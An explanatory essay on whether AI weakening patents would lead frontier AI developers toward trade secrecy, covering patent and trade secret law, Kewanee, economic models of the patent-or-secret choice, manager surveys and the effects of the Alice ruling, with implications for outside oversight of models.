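# If AI weakens patents, will frontier AI developers turn to trade secrecy, and what would that do to oversight?

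## What do patents and trade secrets protect, and what does each reveal to the public?

A patent is a legal right to stop other people from making, using or selling an invention. A government grants it for about 20 years from filing, and in return the inventor publishes how the invention works. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not have it and cannot easily discover it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Trade secret protection requires no government grant and lasts until the information leaks or someone else honestly discovers it.

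The difference matters for artificial intelligence because outsiders who want to check the most capable general-purpose models for dangerous abilities depend on what the developers publish or hand over. These frontier developers are a handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. If AI makes patents harder to obtain or less valuable, the companies may rely more on secrecy. Whether oversight then suffers depends partly on how much outsiders had been learning from patents.

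### The patent bargain

American courts treat a patent as an exchange in which an inventor makes an invention public and receives a period of exclusive use. In *Kewanee Oil Co. v. Bicron Corp.* (1974), Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote for the Supreme Court that the government was "willing to pay the high price of 17 years of exclusive use", the patent term at that time, because a published invention adds to the general store of knowledge and prompts further advances. Once the patent expires, anyone may use the invention.

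The public can often read an invention's description before the patent exists. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) normally keeps a new application confidential for 18 months after filing, then publishes it. Under the rules in the USPTO's *Requests for Nonpublication*, applicants can ask the office not to publish before a patent issues by certifying that they have not filed, and will not file, a counterpart in a country or treaty system that publishes at 18 months. An applicant who is undecided about filing abroad cannot make this certification. A company that also wants protection in Europe or Japan therefore cannot use the exception.

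An invention must pass several tests to qualify for a patent. The first is eligibility. The invention must be a process, a machine, a manufactured article or a composition of matter, and US courts exclude abstract ideas, including mathematics on its own. That exclusion is a problem for machine learning. In September 2025, in *Ex parte Desjardins*, a USPTO appeals panel considered a method of training one model on a series of tasks without letting it forget the earlier ones. *From Abstract to Applied*, by the law firm Foley & Lardner, attributes the method to DeepMind. The panel agreed that the patent claims contained a mathematical concept, but found them eligible because they improved how the model itself operates. In December, the office's deputy commissioner, Kim (2025), added the ruling to the examiners' manual in *Advance notice of change to the MPEP*.

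An eligible invention must also be new compared with the prior art, meaning everything publicly known before the application, and must not have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field. An invention can meet one requirement and fail another, as the DeepMind method did. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Eyes on AI* notes that the panel left in place a rejection for obviousness. An American inventor also loses the right to patent an invention after exploiting it commercially for more than a year before filing, so a company cannot profit from a secret process for a decade and then patent it when the secret starts to leak.

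A patent requires a human inventor, as the US appeals court for patent cases confirmed in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022). Trade secret law has no such rule, according to the law professor Camilla Hrdy in Written Description's *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* (2025). An invention that an AI system made with no human contribution can therefore be a trade secret even though it can't be patented. It is less clear how often AI systems invent things without any human contribution. In a decision reported by Just Patent Law (2026), a European appeal board reasoned that developing something with AI still takes some human input, so an applicant can in principle name the person who supplied it.

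Last, the application must describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to reproduce it. Reddie & Grose's *EPO examiners now raising insufficiency objections to AI inventions* quotes the European Patent Office's guidelines, under which AI applicants must disclose those characteristics of the training data on which the technical effect depends, but generally need not disclose the dataset itself. In one European case, T 0161/18, the appeal board upheld the refusal of an application that described its training data in too little detail. Mondaq's *Training Data in Patent Specifications* adds that the corresponding US application did not have the same outcome.

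A patent gives the public a written description of a method. Patent law does not require the owner to say which products use the method, release the code, or report what goes wrong when the method is used.

### What trade secret law protects

Section 1839 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code defines a trade secret, and the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets owners sue in federal court. Almost any business, scientific or technical information can qualify if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The information must also have independent economic value because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily ascertain it by proper means.

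Nobody examines a trade secret before its owner claims it. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that outsiders cannot tell whether an algorithm qualifies as a trade secret without inspecting it, but inspection might end the secrecy, so most companies simply assert that they have one. When a developer declines to answer a question by citing trade secrecy, it is making a legal claim that, in most cases, no court has tested.

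The reasonable measures are easier to observe. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind recommends giving staff access to model weights only if they need it and only for as long as they need it, with security keys and a dedicated team that watches for unusual use. These measures are meant both to prevent misuse and to protect intellectual property. The law requires only reasonable effort, even if it fails. This helps developers, because *AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks securing weights against the most capable adversaries among the hardest problems in AI security.

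Trade secret owners can sue only for misappropriation. A person misappropriates a secret by acquiring it through "improper means", or by using or disclosing it in breach of a duty or with reason to know that it was improperly obtained or disclosed. Improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage, and breaking a duty of secrecy or inducing someone else to break one. A court can order the wrongdoer to stop and to pay damages. If the misappropriation was wilful and malicious, the court can also award additional damages of up to twice that amount.

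Congress expressly excluded reverse engineering and independent derivation from the list of improper means of acquiring a trade secret. A company that buys a rival's product and works out how it functions has done nothing wrong, and neither has one that reaches the same idea through its own research. Trade secret law grew out of rules about honest dealing, and neither company has cheated anyone. The exclusion also fits the patent bargain. A patent protects its owner even against people who discover the invention honestly, but the owner must publish the invention, and the protection expires. If trade secret law gave the same protection, owners could have it without publishing and with no expiry date. The American Bar Association's handbook *Reverse Engineering* (2017) reports that every state's trade secret law permits reverse engineering and that the Supreme Court has called it an "essential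 part of innovation".

The boundary between lawful and improper methods is less settled for AI services. Hrdy (2025), in *OpenEvidence v. Pathway*, asks whether terms of use that prohibit reverse engineering can make an otherwise lawful method improper, and courts have not yet given a general answer.

### Kewanee and the case for coexistence

If the law protects inventions that are kept secret, the patent system might lose the disclosures that justify it. That was the issue in *Kewanee*. Harshaw Chemical, a division of Kewanee Oil, began research in 1949 into synthetic crystals that detect radiation. It spent over $1 million, and by 1966 it could grow a 17-inch crystal, which nobody had done before. Several employees who had signed confidentiality agreements then left for Bicron, a competitor founded in August 1969, which had grown its own 17-inch crystal by April 1970. A trial court barred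 the former employees from using or disclosing 20 of the 40 trade secrets that Harshaw claimed. An appeals court reversed, reasoning that Ohio could not protect as secrets inventions that federal law encouraged inventors to patent and publish.

The Supreme Court sided with Harshaw. Burger sorted inventions by whether their owners believe they can be patented. If owners know that no patent is available, abolishing trade secret protection would bring no extra disclosure. If they have real doubts, abolition would push some of them to apply, and a number of the resulting patents would be bad ones. The public has most to lose from secrecy when an invention clearly deserves a patent, but Burger predicted that hardly anyone with a sound patent in reach would settle for secrecy, because a patent is a "barrier" and trade secret law a "sieve". He called the possibility "remote indeed" and added that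 if it did happen, another inventor would probably make the same discovery before long.

Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed with the outcome but doubted the Court's prediction. He wrote that trade secret protection, which has no time limit, can be better than a patent for an inventor who plans to use an invention and not license it, and that this case might be an example. Justice William Douglas dissented, objecting that Harshaw had obtained a permanent injunction against its former employees without disclosing anything.

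Burger offered no data on how inventors behave, so the argument that patents and trade secrets can coexist peacefully rests on a 1974 guess about incentives. The guess is strongest for inventors who are confident of getting a patent. Burger expected most inventors who were in doubt to apply as well, because a patent promises so much more than a secret, but conceded that the risk of a court later invalidating the patent may well deter some. If AI makes patents less certain, more inventions will fall into this doubtful group, where the Court's reassurance is weaker. The opinion warned that state secrecy law could not stand if it created a substantial risk of inventors avoiding patents, but that warning concerned the states, and Congress has since backed trade secret protection itself.

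### The parts of a frontier model

A frontier model is several kinds of information at once, and the two systems fit them unevenly.

| Part | What it is | Can a customer see it? | Could a patent describe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers, often many billions, that training adjusts and that determine the model's output | No, unless the developer releases them | Poorly; the method of producing them is a better candidate |
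| Architecture | The types, sizes and arrangement of the model's layers | No, though outputs can give away some details | Yes |
| Training recipe | The methods, settings and sequence of training steps | No | Yes, one method at a time |
| Training data | The text, images and human feedback the model learns from | Mostly no | Its relevant characteristics; seldom the dataset |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that the developer or operator places before a conversation | Not normally, though some users manage to extract it | The wording, no; a prompting technique, perhaps |
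| Reasoning traces | Intermediate text that a model generates before its answer | In full, in summary or not at all, as the developer chooses | The text, no; a method of producing it, perhaps |
| Safety tests | Trials for dangerous behaviour, with their results | Only what the developer publishes | A test method, yes; the results, no |

Competitors can open accounts and see whatever customers see, which gives developers a reason to show customers little. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, describe the motives for withholding each part of an AI system. Weights are expensive to produce. Better architectures and training methods let a rival get more from the same computing power; the researchers cite an estimate that algorithmic progress halves the computation needed for a given performance roughly every eight months.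 Developers may also withhold the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next words, because these can reveal something about its architecture. Data can be costly or private, and not disclosing it can help a company defend itself against copyright claims. Safeguards are easier to defeat if a description of them leaks, and good ones are a commercial asset that competitors would like to copy.

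Hrdy thinks most of these parts, including weights and system prompts, could qualify as trade secrets. Model outputs are harder to protect as trade secrets, according to Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context*, because the developer sells them to the public. Reasoning traces that customers can read are hard to protect for the same reason.

Patents suit architectures and training methods, which are what a rival engineer would most like to read about. They were never a way to disclose test results or the contents of a particular training set. If a developer stopped patenting altogether, the public would lose some technical knowledge but very little evidence about whether a given model is safe.

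### Secret from whom?

An owner can share a trade secret in confidence without losing protection, an old rule that Burger restated in *Kewanee*. In the same case, Marshall pointed to federal statutes that protect trade secrets held by government agencies. The 2016 Act supports the same conclusion. In the definition of a trade secret, Congress replaced a reference to "the public" with people who could obtain economic value from the information, which describes a competitor far better than a safety regulator.

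The effect of disclosing a trade secret therefore depends on who receives it. Publication ends the secret permanently, but it can remain a secret if the developer shares it only with a regulator that has legal powers and a legal duty of confidence, or with an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement.

A developer can disclose a model's size to a regulator without making it public. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary route to complying with the EU's AI Act, includes a form on which developers record a model's total number of parameters, roughly the count of its weights, to at least two significant figures. The AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for such models, can request that number, but it must state its legal basis and purpose and protect trade secrets. National authorities and companies that build products on the model get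 only a range, and the top range is "more than one trillion". A rival that builds on the model might therefore learn only that it has more than a trillion parameters, while the AI Office could learn whether it has 1.2 trillion or 9.5 trillion. The code encourages developers to consider publishing what they document but does not require it.

Unless a law gives outside auditors access to a developer's confidential information, they get it by contract, usually with a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) that forbids them to reveal specified information. The developer has a large say in the terms. Bucknall and colleagues list model internals, training data, details of the architecture and a version of the model without its safeguards among the things evaluators may need, and developers have reason to keep all of these private. Evaluators also have secrets of their own, such as test questions that lose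 their value once a developer has trained a model on them.

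## How does a firm choose between a patent and a secret?

In *Kewanee*, Chief Justice Burger predicted that an inventor who could get a sound patent would almost never settle for secrecy. *The Choice between Formal and Informal Intellectual Property* (Hall, Helmers and colleagues, 2014), a review of the economic research, opens with this prediction and an objection to such reasoning from *Some Economics of Trade Secret Law* (Friedman, Landes and Posner, 1991). A firm compares the profits from each option, and a trade secret can be worth more than a patent because its protection, though weaker, can last longer.

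### A simple model

Suppose an invention earns a firm an extra profit of p each year as long as nobody else can use it. The firm discounts future profits at a yearly rate r, because money that arrives later is worth less. Two things can end the profit. Rivals may learn the secret through a leak, reverse engineering or their own research, at a yearly rate h (the discovery rate), or something better may replace the invention, at a yearly rate d (the obsolescence rate).

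The chance that the secret is still both safe and useful after t years is e^(−(h+d)t). Adding up the discounted profits over all future years, weighted by that chance, gives:

Value of secrecy = p / (r + h + d)

A patent removes the risk of discovery, but it expires after T years and may not work perfectly. Patent strength, s, is the share of the profit from exclusivity that the firm expects the patent to preserve, from 0 to 1. A strength of 0.8 could mean that the patent has four chances in five of surviving a court challenge. If we ignore fees and delay:

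Value of a patent = s × p × (1 − e^(−(r+d)T)) / (r + d)

In the base case, the yearly profit is 100, the discount rate is 10%, the discovery rate is 5%, there is no obsolescence and the patent lasts 20 years. Secrecy is worth 100/0.15, or about 667. The patent is worth about 865 times s, the share of the profit it preserves. The two are equal when s is about 0.77, so the firm should patent only if it expects s to be higher than that.

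With a discovery rate of 5%, a secret lasts 20 years on average, the same as the patent term. A perfect patent is nevertheless worth 30% more. The secret could fail at any time, with a 22% chance of failure in the first five years, when profits are worth the most. The break-even point moves a long way as secrets become easier or harder to keep:

| Discovery rate (h) | Value of secrecy | Patent strength needed to make patenting pay |
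|---|---|---|
| 1% | 909 | Above 1, so never |
| 2% | 833 | 0.96 |
| 5% | 667 | 0.77 |
| 10% | 500 | 0.58 |
| 20% | 333 | 0.39 |

Secrecy is worth more than even a perfect patent if the secret's discovery rate is below about 1.6%. AI could change both this rate and the strength of patents, so weaker patents alone do not determine which option firms will choose.

### Three inventors who would choose secrecy

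Friedman and colleagues describe three situations in which a rational inventor keeps an invention secret. In one, the invention is patentable but has only modest value. A patent application has large fixed costs, whereas the cost of guarding a secret is roughly proportional to what a thief would gain from it. In the formulas above, p cancels out, so the break-even point doesn't depend on the invention's value, but it does once fees are included. Suppose s is 0.9 and a patent costs 20 more than secrecy. If the invention earns 100 a year, a patent is worth about 112 more than secrecy before costs, so the firm should apply. If it earns 10 a year, the patent is worth only 11 more, so the firm should keep the invention secret.

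Another inventor, shown in the top row of the table, could get a patent but expects nobody else to find the invention until long after the patent would have expired. The remaining inventor cannot get a patent, perhaps because the patent office thinks the invention obvious, but believes others will take years to find it. Here s is zero, so any secrecy is better than no protection.

These cases are also an argument for trade secret law. An inventor who keeps an "obvious" invention secret is in effect betting that the patent office is wrong. If a competitor invents the same thing a year later, the office was right and the reward ends. If nobody does, the inventor earns roughly what a patent would have paid. Secrecy can therefore give five years of protection to an invention that deserves five, which patent law can't do because it has one standard term.

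Friedman and colleagues accept that secrecy harms society, since the public learns nothing and rivals may repeat the work. They argue that the harm is limited because the inventor cannot stop others from developing the same invention. A later inventor may even patent it and force the first one out of the market. They defend the freedom to reverse engineer because every firm that produces information also uses information from others, so each gains from a rule that lets all of them study one another's products.

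Besen and Raskind (1991) found this account useful but were "less sanguine" that intellectual property law is as efficient as it implies, and thought only more data could settle the question. The account explains well why a firm might want secrecy, but it is weaker as a defence of the law because it covers the benefits to inventors and rivals and largely leaves out anyone else who might need the information.

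### What the formulas leave out

The model leaves out several practical costs. One comes from the gap between publication, normally at 18 months, and the grant of the patent. If the patent is granted after 30 months and rivals can copy the invention freely during the year in between, the patent in the base case is worth about 783 times s, and the break-even strength rises from 0.77 to 0.85.

Enforcing a patent is expensive too. Hall and colleagues report that a patent case in the United Kingdom typically costs the two sides a total of £1 million to £6 million. Secrecy has drawbacks as well, because a firm may have to divide up its work so that few people understand all of it. Hall and colleagues give the example of the recipe for Thomas's English Muffins. According to press reports of a court case, only seven employees knew every step, and the case began when one of them accepted a job with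 a competitor.

The formulas compare two ways of protecting a finished invention, so they leave out the value of keeping unfinished work and failed experiments secret. If a company runs many expensive experiments, its list of failures may be worth a good deal to a competitor.

The model's most serious omission is how rivals respond. It assumes they only discover the secret by chance, at a constant rate. Real competitors also read patents and draw conclusions from them, do their own research, and sometimes file first. The main economic theories differ mostly in which of these reactions they include.

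### What rivals learn from a patent

Horstmann, MacDonald and Slivinski (1985), in *Patents as Information Transfer Mechanisms*, assumed that an innovator knows more than its rivals about how much money an imitator could make, and that rivals can sometimes imitate a patented invention profitably without infringing. Rivals therefore look for clues in the innovator's decision to patent. In the model, the innovator's best strategy is to patent only some inventions, because rivals could infer nothing from a patent if it patented everything. Rivals stay out of the market when they see a patent and imitate when they don't.

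That model treats a patent as a single signal, whereas Anton and Yao's (2004) *Little patents and big secrets* lets the innovator choose how much to reveal. One firm has found a cheaper way to make a product, and its rival knows what the old method costs but not the new one. The innovator decides whether to patent and how much of the method to disclose. The rival then decides whether to copy what it has seen, at the risk of paying damages if the method is patented. Finally, both firms decide how much to produce.

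Disclosure helps the rival to copy, but it can also help the innovator. A rival that believes it faces a very cheap producer will make less, which leaves more of the market to the innovator. The balance depends on the size of the invention:

- If the improvement is small, copying is not worth the risk of damages. The innovator patents the method and reveals all of it.
- If the improvement is medium-sized, the rival will copy. The innovator patents but holds something back, and the damages it expects to collect work like a licence fee.
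- If the improvement is large and patents are weak, the innovator does not patent. It reveals little and relies on its lower costs, because it earns more by outselling the rival than it would by suing.

In this theory, weaker patents reduce disclosure even among inventions that firms still patent. Suppose the price starts at 100 and falls steadily as the two firms sell more, and the old method costs 50 a unit. If a copier expects to pay 20% of its revenue in damages, the formula that Hall and colleagues set out counts an invention as "small", and so safe to patent and publish in full, if it lowers the unit cost to no less than about 39. If expected damages fall to 10% of revenue, that limit rises to about 45, and inventions that lower the cost to between 39 and 45 are no longer safe to publish in full.

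Anton and Yao give Ford as a possible example. The company disclosed a great deal about its moving assembly line without legal protection, perhaps to show competitors how cheaply it could build cars. Hall and colleagues doubt that the example fits, because the assembly line was largely a way of organising work and Ford may not have been able to patent it.

### When a rival may patent first

Inventors often reach the same idea at about the same time, a possibility that Anton and Yao leave out by assuming, for simplicity, that the rival does no research of its own. The legal scholar Mark Lemley, whose examples Hall and colleagues cite, found that this happened with the steam engine, the telegraph, the sewing machine, the telephone and the light bulb. He described the patent as "a stick with which to threaten the slow". For each of these inventions, one inventor got a patent and the others got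 nothing.

Kultti, Takalo and Toikka (2007), in *Secrecy versus patenting*, show how this threat changes the choice. Two firms work on the same problem, and each must decide what to do with a successful invention before it knows whether the other has succeeded. Suppose that each has a 50% chance of success, that a secret has an 80% chance of staying safe, and that a patent has only a 60% chance of holding up. A firm that has the invention to itself earns 100, two firms that share it earn 40 each, and if both apply for the patent a coin toss decides who gets it. One firm's expected profit is then:

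| | Rival would keep it secret | Rival would patent |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps it secret | 28 | 20 |
| Firm patents | 30 | 22.5 |

Each firm does better by patenting, whatever its rival does, even though a secret is safer than a patent. A firm that relies on secrecy earns nothing if its rival patents the same invention. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both firms patent and expect 22.5 each, although each would expect 28 if both kept the invention secret.

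The result depends on how likely a rival is to succeed. If each firm has only a 10% chance of success, secrecy yields about 7.5 versus 6 for patenting when the rival would keep its invention secret, and 7.2 versus 5.7 when the rival would patent.

The full model has many firms and many ideas, and the firms also decide how much to spend on research. If each idea attracts one successful developer on average, all firms patent once a patent is at least 58% as protective as secrecy, and none patent below 37%. Between these limits, some firms patent and others keep identical inventions secret. If the average is only 0.1 developers, the limits rise to about 95% and 90%. In a crowded field, a gradual weakening of patents could therefore have no effect for a long time and then cause a gradual shift towards secrecy.

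A weakness of the simple model is that it combines leaks and independent invention into one discovery rate. A leak can end the firm's lead, but an independent inventor who files for a patent on the method may also stop the firm from using it. Two firms with the same discovery rate could therefore choose differently, and the one that worries mainly about other inventors has more reason to patent.

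Two things reduce the risk that a rival will patent an invention a firm has kept secret. Some countries, including the United States in certain cases, let a firm that was already using an invention in secret continue after someone else patents it. Kultti and colleagues note that these prior-user rights would weaken the incentive to patent. A firm that gives up patents may also still publish the idea itself, which makes it prior art and stops competitors from patenting it. Hall and colleagues point out that Kultti's model ignores this option, and they describe other work in which a firm keeps an invention secret but publishes just enough to block a rival's patent application.

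### Are the biggest inventions patented or hidden?

Economists disagree most sharply about large inventions. Anton and Yao expect firms to hide them when patents are weak. In a 2011 model by the economist Mosel, which Hall and colleagues summarise, firms do the opposite. Mosel added inventions of different sizes and a filing cost to Kultti's framework. Firms in the model keep small inventions secret because patenting them isn't worth the cost, but they patent large ones because they have too much to lose if a competitor files first.

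Much of the disagreement arises because the models assume different rivals. In Anton and Yao's model, the main danger is publication, because it helps a copier who could not have made the invention alone. Mosel's innovator competes with another inventor, so delay in patenting is the greater risk. Mosel also assumes that anyone who patents must disclose everything, while Anton and Yao allow the innovator to withhold part of the method.

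Hall and colleagues think Mosel's result fits the evidence on firms' behaviour much better. They add that a firm's ability to hide the invention, which Mosel's model holds constant, may matter more than the invention's size. Other models do predict secrecy for big inventions, for different reasons. In one by Bhattacharya and Guriev, an inventor sells a discovery to companies that will develop it, and prefers secrecy when the discovery is valuable and hard to write down.

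How easily an invention can be hidden is probably the better guide to what AI companies will choose. Kultti and colleagues observe that a process which is hard to reverse engineer is also hard to protect with a patent, because the owner cannot tell from a competitor's product whether it was made using the process. Methods of training models fit that description. Secrecy protects them fairly well, and a patent would publish them while giving the owner little chance of catching infringers. But several laboratories working on the same problems are likely to find similar methods, which is when defensive patents make sense. We cannot tell from the theories which effect is larger.

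### Patenting the visible part and hiding the rest

Most products contain many inventions, and a firm can choose between a patent and secrecy for each one. *Secrecy and Patents* (Png, 2017) models a product that a competitor can match only by inventing around every patented technology and reverse engineering every secret one.

Suppose a product uses two technologies. Customers can see how one of them works, so a rival has a 90% chance of reverse engineering it but only a 40% chance of inventing around a patent on it. The other is a production method that never leaves the factory. A rival has a 20% chance of working it out and a 70% chance of inventing around a patent. If the firm patents both, the rival has a 28% chance of matching the product. If it keeps both secret, the chance is 18%. If it patents the visible technology and hides the production method, the chance falls to 8%.

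The calculation assumes that the rival needs both technologies and that success with one does not make the other easier. Neither will always be true, but the example shows why a company might hold thousands of patents and still be very secretive. A patent count is therefore a poor measure of how much a company is hiding. In Png's model, stronger trade secret law leads a firm to patent fewer of the technologies in each product. But it also makes more products worth selling, and the firm patents some of the technologies in each, so the total number of patents could rise or fall.

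Firms can also split a single invention, patenting part of it and keeping the rest secret. Hall and colleagues describe the early organic chemical industry, where companies patented individual compounds but kept secret how best to combine them. A patent need not disclose everything the inventor's staff have learned about making the invention cheaply and reliably. US courts could once invalidate a patent if the inventor had concealed the best way of carrying out the invention. Congress removed that penalty in 2011, which made it safer to withhold such know-how.

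An AI company could do the same by patenting a feature that customers can see and keeping its training recipe secret. If AI weakened patents, the company would have less reason to patent the feature, but it would keep the recipe secret either way.

### Lead time and complementary assets

A firm may not need either form of protection if competitors take a long time to catch up, since they may know how a product works before they can make it. If a competitor in the base case needs two years to release its own version after learning the secret, the secret is worth about 727 instead of 667. If the patent gains nothing from the delay, because rivals can prepare before it expires, the break-even strength rises from 0.77 to 0.84.

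The size of the lead matters even more when each invention helps with the next. Hall and colleagues describe models by Schneider and by Zaby in which a firm with a moderate lead prefers to patent, but a firm far ahead prefers secrecy because a patent would help its competitors join the race. In a model by Henry and Ruiz-Aliseda, an innovator can also lengthen its lead by making its product expensive to reverse engineer. Each imitator then waits for another to pay for the work so that it can copy the result, and the innovator keeps the market to itself while they wait.

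In a broader account of who profits from an invention, the economist David Teece (1986) argued that patents are especially poor at protecting processes, and that secrecy can work if the product does not reveal the technology. Secrecy works best when the knowledge is tacit, meaning that people can pass it on by demonstration but find it hard to put into words. *Capturing Value from Technological Innovation*, in which Teece restates this account, adds that who profits also depends on whether the industry has settled on a dominant design and on who owns the complementary assets, which are the things a firm needs to sell an invention, such as factories, distribution and customer support.

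When imitation is easy, the profits may go to the owner of those assets rather than the inventor. For a frontier developer, they include data centres and a large user base. A company that has both can lose a secret and still keep most of its customers, while a small laboratory with a better idea but no computing power may earn very little from it. The well-equipped company therefore has less to lose if its patents weaken or one of its secrets gets out.

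## What have firms done when patents weakened or secrecy law grew stronger?

Economists have studied this by asking research managers what protects their inventions, and by comparing companies before and after a change in the law. Secrets are hard to study either way because companies have good reason to hide them, whereas patents are published. Contigiani, Hsu and Barankay (2018), in *Trade Secrets*, think this is probably why most research is about patents, even though managers rate patents as much less important than secrecy. Researchers usually have to infer secrecy from something they can count, such as a fall in patenting or a mention of confidentiality agreements in an annual report.

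### What managers say

In the Yale survey, which Levin and colleagues published in 1987, about 650 research managers in more than 100 manufacturing industries scored each method of protection on a seven-point scale. Cohen, Nelson and Walsh (2000) reported on the Carnegie Mellon survey of 1994, in which managers at 1,165 large manufacturers estimated the share of their innovations that each method had protected effectively. Hall and colleagues give the averages:

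| Method | Yale, products | Yale, processes | Carnegie Mellon, products | Carnegie Mellon, processes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time | 5.4 | 5.1 | 53% | 38% |
| Secrecy | 3.6 | 4.3 | 51% | 51% |
| Patents | 4.3 | 3.5 | 35% | 23% |

Managers in the Yale survey rated patents above secrecy for protecting new products. By 1994 the order had reversed, but the two surveys used different questions, so their results can't show how large the change was. Respondents to both surveys rated patents lower for processes than for products. A process may not qualify for a patent, the patent may reveal too much to competitors, and competitors can often find a way around it. Makers of drugs and medical equipment rated patents highest, while firms in paper, printing and publishing rated them lowest.

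These rankings depend on which firms are surveyed. Hall and colleagues also list a German survey of 522 companies that had each filed at least three European patent applications. Of these companies, 79% rated patents highly and 58% rated secrecy highly. Large Japanese manufacturers in 1994 also preferred patents, which they considered effective for 38% of their product innovations, compared with 26% for secrecy.

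The Yale and Carnegie Mellon surveys mostly covered large manufacturers, as Mezzanotti and Simcoe point out in *Innovation and Appropriability*. The same economists turned to a US Census survey that sampled more than 40,000 companies a year, in every industry except farming, and combined its results for 2008 to 2015. Mezzanotti and Simcoe (2025), in *Innovation, Patenting and Appropriability*, found that only 1.4% of American companies obtain patents, but that these companies do 87% of the research and development (R&D). Across all companies, 14% called trade secrets at least somewhat important and 5% said the same of patents. Among the companies that the Census actually sampled, which are larger and do more research, the figures were 52% and 35%. The gap between secrets and patents varied a good deal by industry:

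| Industry | Patents at least somewhat important | Trade secrets at least somewhat important |
|---|---|---|
| Life sciences | 53% | 63% |
| Information technology | 15% | 38% |
| Manufacturing | 13% | 31% |
| Retail | 5% | 15% |
| Other | 2% | 9% |

How much companies value patents and trade secrets depends about as much on their size as on their industry. Among companies with sales above $1 billion, 34% valued patents and 40% valued trade secrets. Among those with sales below $10 million, 3% valued patents and 13% valued trade secrets. A frontier developer such as Google is in information technology, which suggests it would prefer secrecy, but it is also one of the largest companies in the world, and large companies valued the two almost equally. The Census did not ask about lead time or complementary assets, which may matter more to such a company than patents or secrecy.

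Mezzanotti and Simcoe found that companies which value one form of protection tend to value the others too, and they take this as a sign that firms cannot easily replace one with another. A simpler explanation is that a company with a lot of valuable technology will want to protect all of it, and may patent the parts that customers can see and hide the rest. That company could still switch an invention between patenting and secrecy if the law changed, but we cannot learn from surveys taken at a single time whether it would.

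### What happened after *Alice*

The closest thing to an experiment with weaker patents began in June 2014, when the US Supreme Court decided *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank International*. Alice owned patents on a computerised scheme for reducing risk in financial trades. The Court ruled that the scheme was an abstract idea and that carrying out a known idea on a computer does not make it patentable. Under the test the Court applied, a judge or examiner asks whether a patent claim covers an abstract idea and, if so, whether the claim adds enough to make the idea patentable. The Court did not define "abstract" or say how much is enough. Owners of existing software patents could no longer be sure that a court would uphold them, and new software patents became harder to get.

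Few companies could have prepared for the ruling, because the lower courts had disagreed about the case. When ten appeals judges heard it together, they split five to five on some of the claims. *Alice* is therefore useful to economists, because a change in behaviour after June 2014 is unlikely to have been planned earlier.

Acikalin, Caskurlu and colleagues (2024), in *Intellectual Property Protection Lost and Competition*, measured how much each company had lost. They collected 33,734 applications that examiners had rejected because of *Alice*. They used most of these, along with patents that examiners had granted in related fields, to train a language model to predict rejections. On applications it had not seen, the model was right about 80% of the time, compared with 67% for always predicting that the patent would survive. They then applied the model to 642,678 patents granted before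 the ruling, and it flagged 111,420 of them, or 17%, as likely to fail in court.

The study measured each company's exposure to the ruling by multiplying the value of each of its patents by that patent's chance of failing, then dividing the total by the company's sales. It compared 2011–2013 with 2015–2017 for 3,402 listed companies, of which 1,020 owned affected patents and the rest competed with them. The table below shows the estimated effect of being one standard deviation (a measure of how much companies differ) more exposed. The figures in brackets come from a second calculation that values patents by how often later patents cite them rather than by the stock market's reaction to them. "Large" companies have more assets than the typical company among their close competitors.

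| Outcome | Large companies | Small companies |
|---|---|---|
| Patents relative to sales | −51% (−75%) | −68% (−49%) |
| R&D relative to sales | No significant change | +93% (+56%) |
| Venture capital going to new competitors | Smaller increase | +105% (+66%) |
| Sales growth | +1.2 points (+1.3) | Not a main result |
| Operating margin | No significant change | −30.9 points (−18.6) |

Small and large companies both patented less after the ruling. Acikalin and colleagues estimate that by 2017 it was preventing at least 3,237 patents a year in the 20 technical fields it affected most. Small companies did badly as new competitors moved in and existing ones made their products more similar. The small companies then spent more on research, perhaps to regain an advantage their patents no longer gave them. Large companies grew faster, faced fewer patent lawsuits and bought fewer other companies.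 Acikalin and colleagues suggest that a large company has less reason to buy a small one if it can use the small company's technology for free.

The evidence on secrecy is thinner. The 2022 version of *Intellectual Property Protection Lost and Competition* says in its abstract that employees of small companies signed more non-disclosure agreements after *Alice*, but the study measured only the share of paragraphs in each company's annual report that mentioned these agreements. A company that starts to worry about competitors might write more about agreements its staff signed years before. Congress also passed the Defend Trade Secrets Act in 2016, in the middle of the post-*Alice* period studied, and the companies that had lost most from *Alice* may have taken the most notice of it.

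Some company lawyers did describe switching directly from patents to secrecy. In Managing IP's *Alice five years on*, the senior counsel of a US insurance company recalled that inventions that were no longer eligible for patents "went right to trade secret protection". Friedman and colleagues would expect this of an inventor who can't get a patent. But the company may not have become more secretive overall. Software companies had always hidden most of their code, and rejected patent applications would often have described ideas that people in the industry already knew. The public therefore probably lost less useful information than one might infer from the number of missing patents.

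The results for large companies are the better guide to frontier developers. These companies cut their patenting sharply, with no significant change in research spending and no sign of damage to their business. Investors seem to have expected little damage, because the ruling had little effect on most share prices. Around the day of the decision, companies with average exposure lost about 0.1% relative to the market, and the most exposed 5% lost about 0.8%.

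*Alice* also affected AI developers directly, because it applies to software. OpenAI started in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, so neither has operated under the more generous rules that preceded it. Mezzanotti and Simcoe found that companies' reliance on patents and secrets varies little with company age, and suggest that founders may decide early how much to rely on each. If they are right, weakening patents further would change little at a company that had built its business without relying on them.

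### What happened when secrecy law grew stronger

American states, by contrast, strengthened trade secret law. Until about 1980, judges developed this law case by case, and some states had hardly any. In 1979 a national body that drafts model laws for the states proposed the Uniform Trade Secrets Act. The Act removed a requirement that a secret be in continuous business use and made it unlawful to acquire a secret improperly, even without using it. Forty-four states had adopted it by 2010, in different years.

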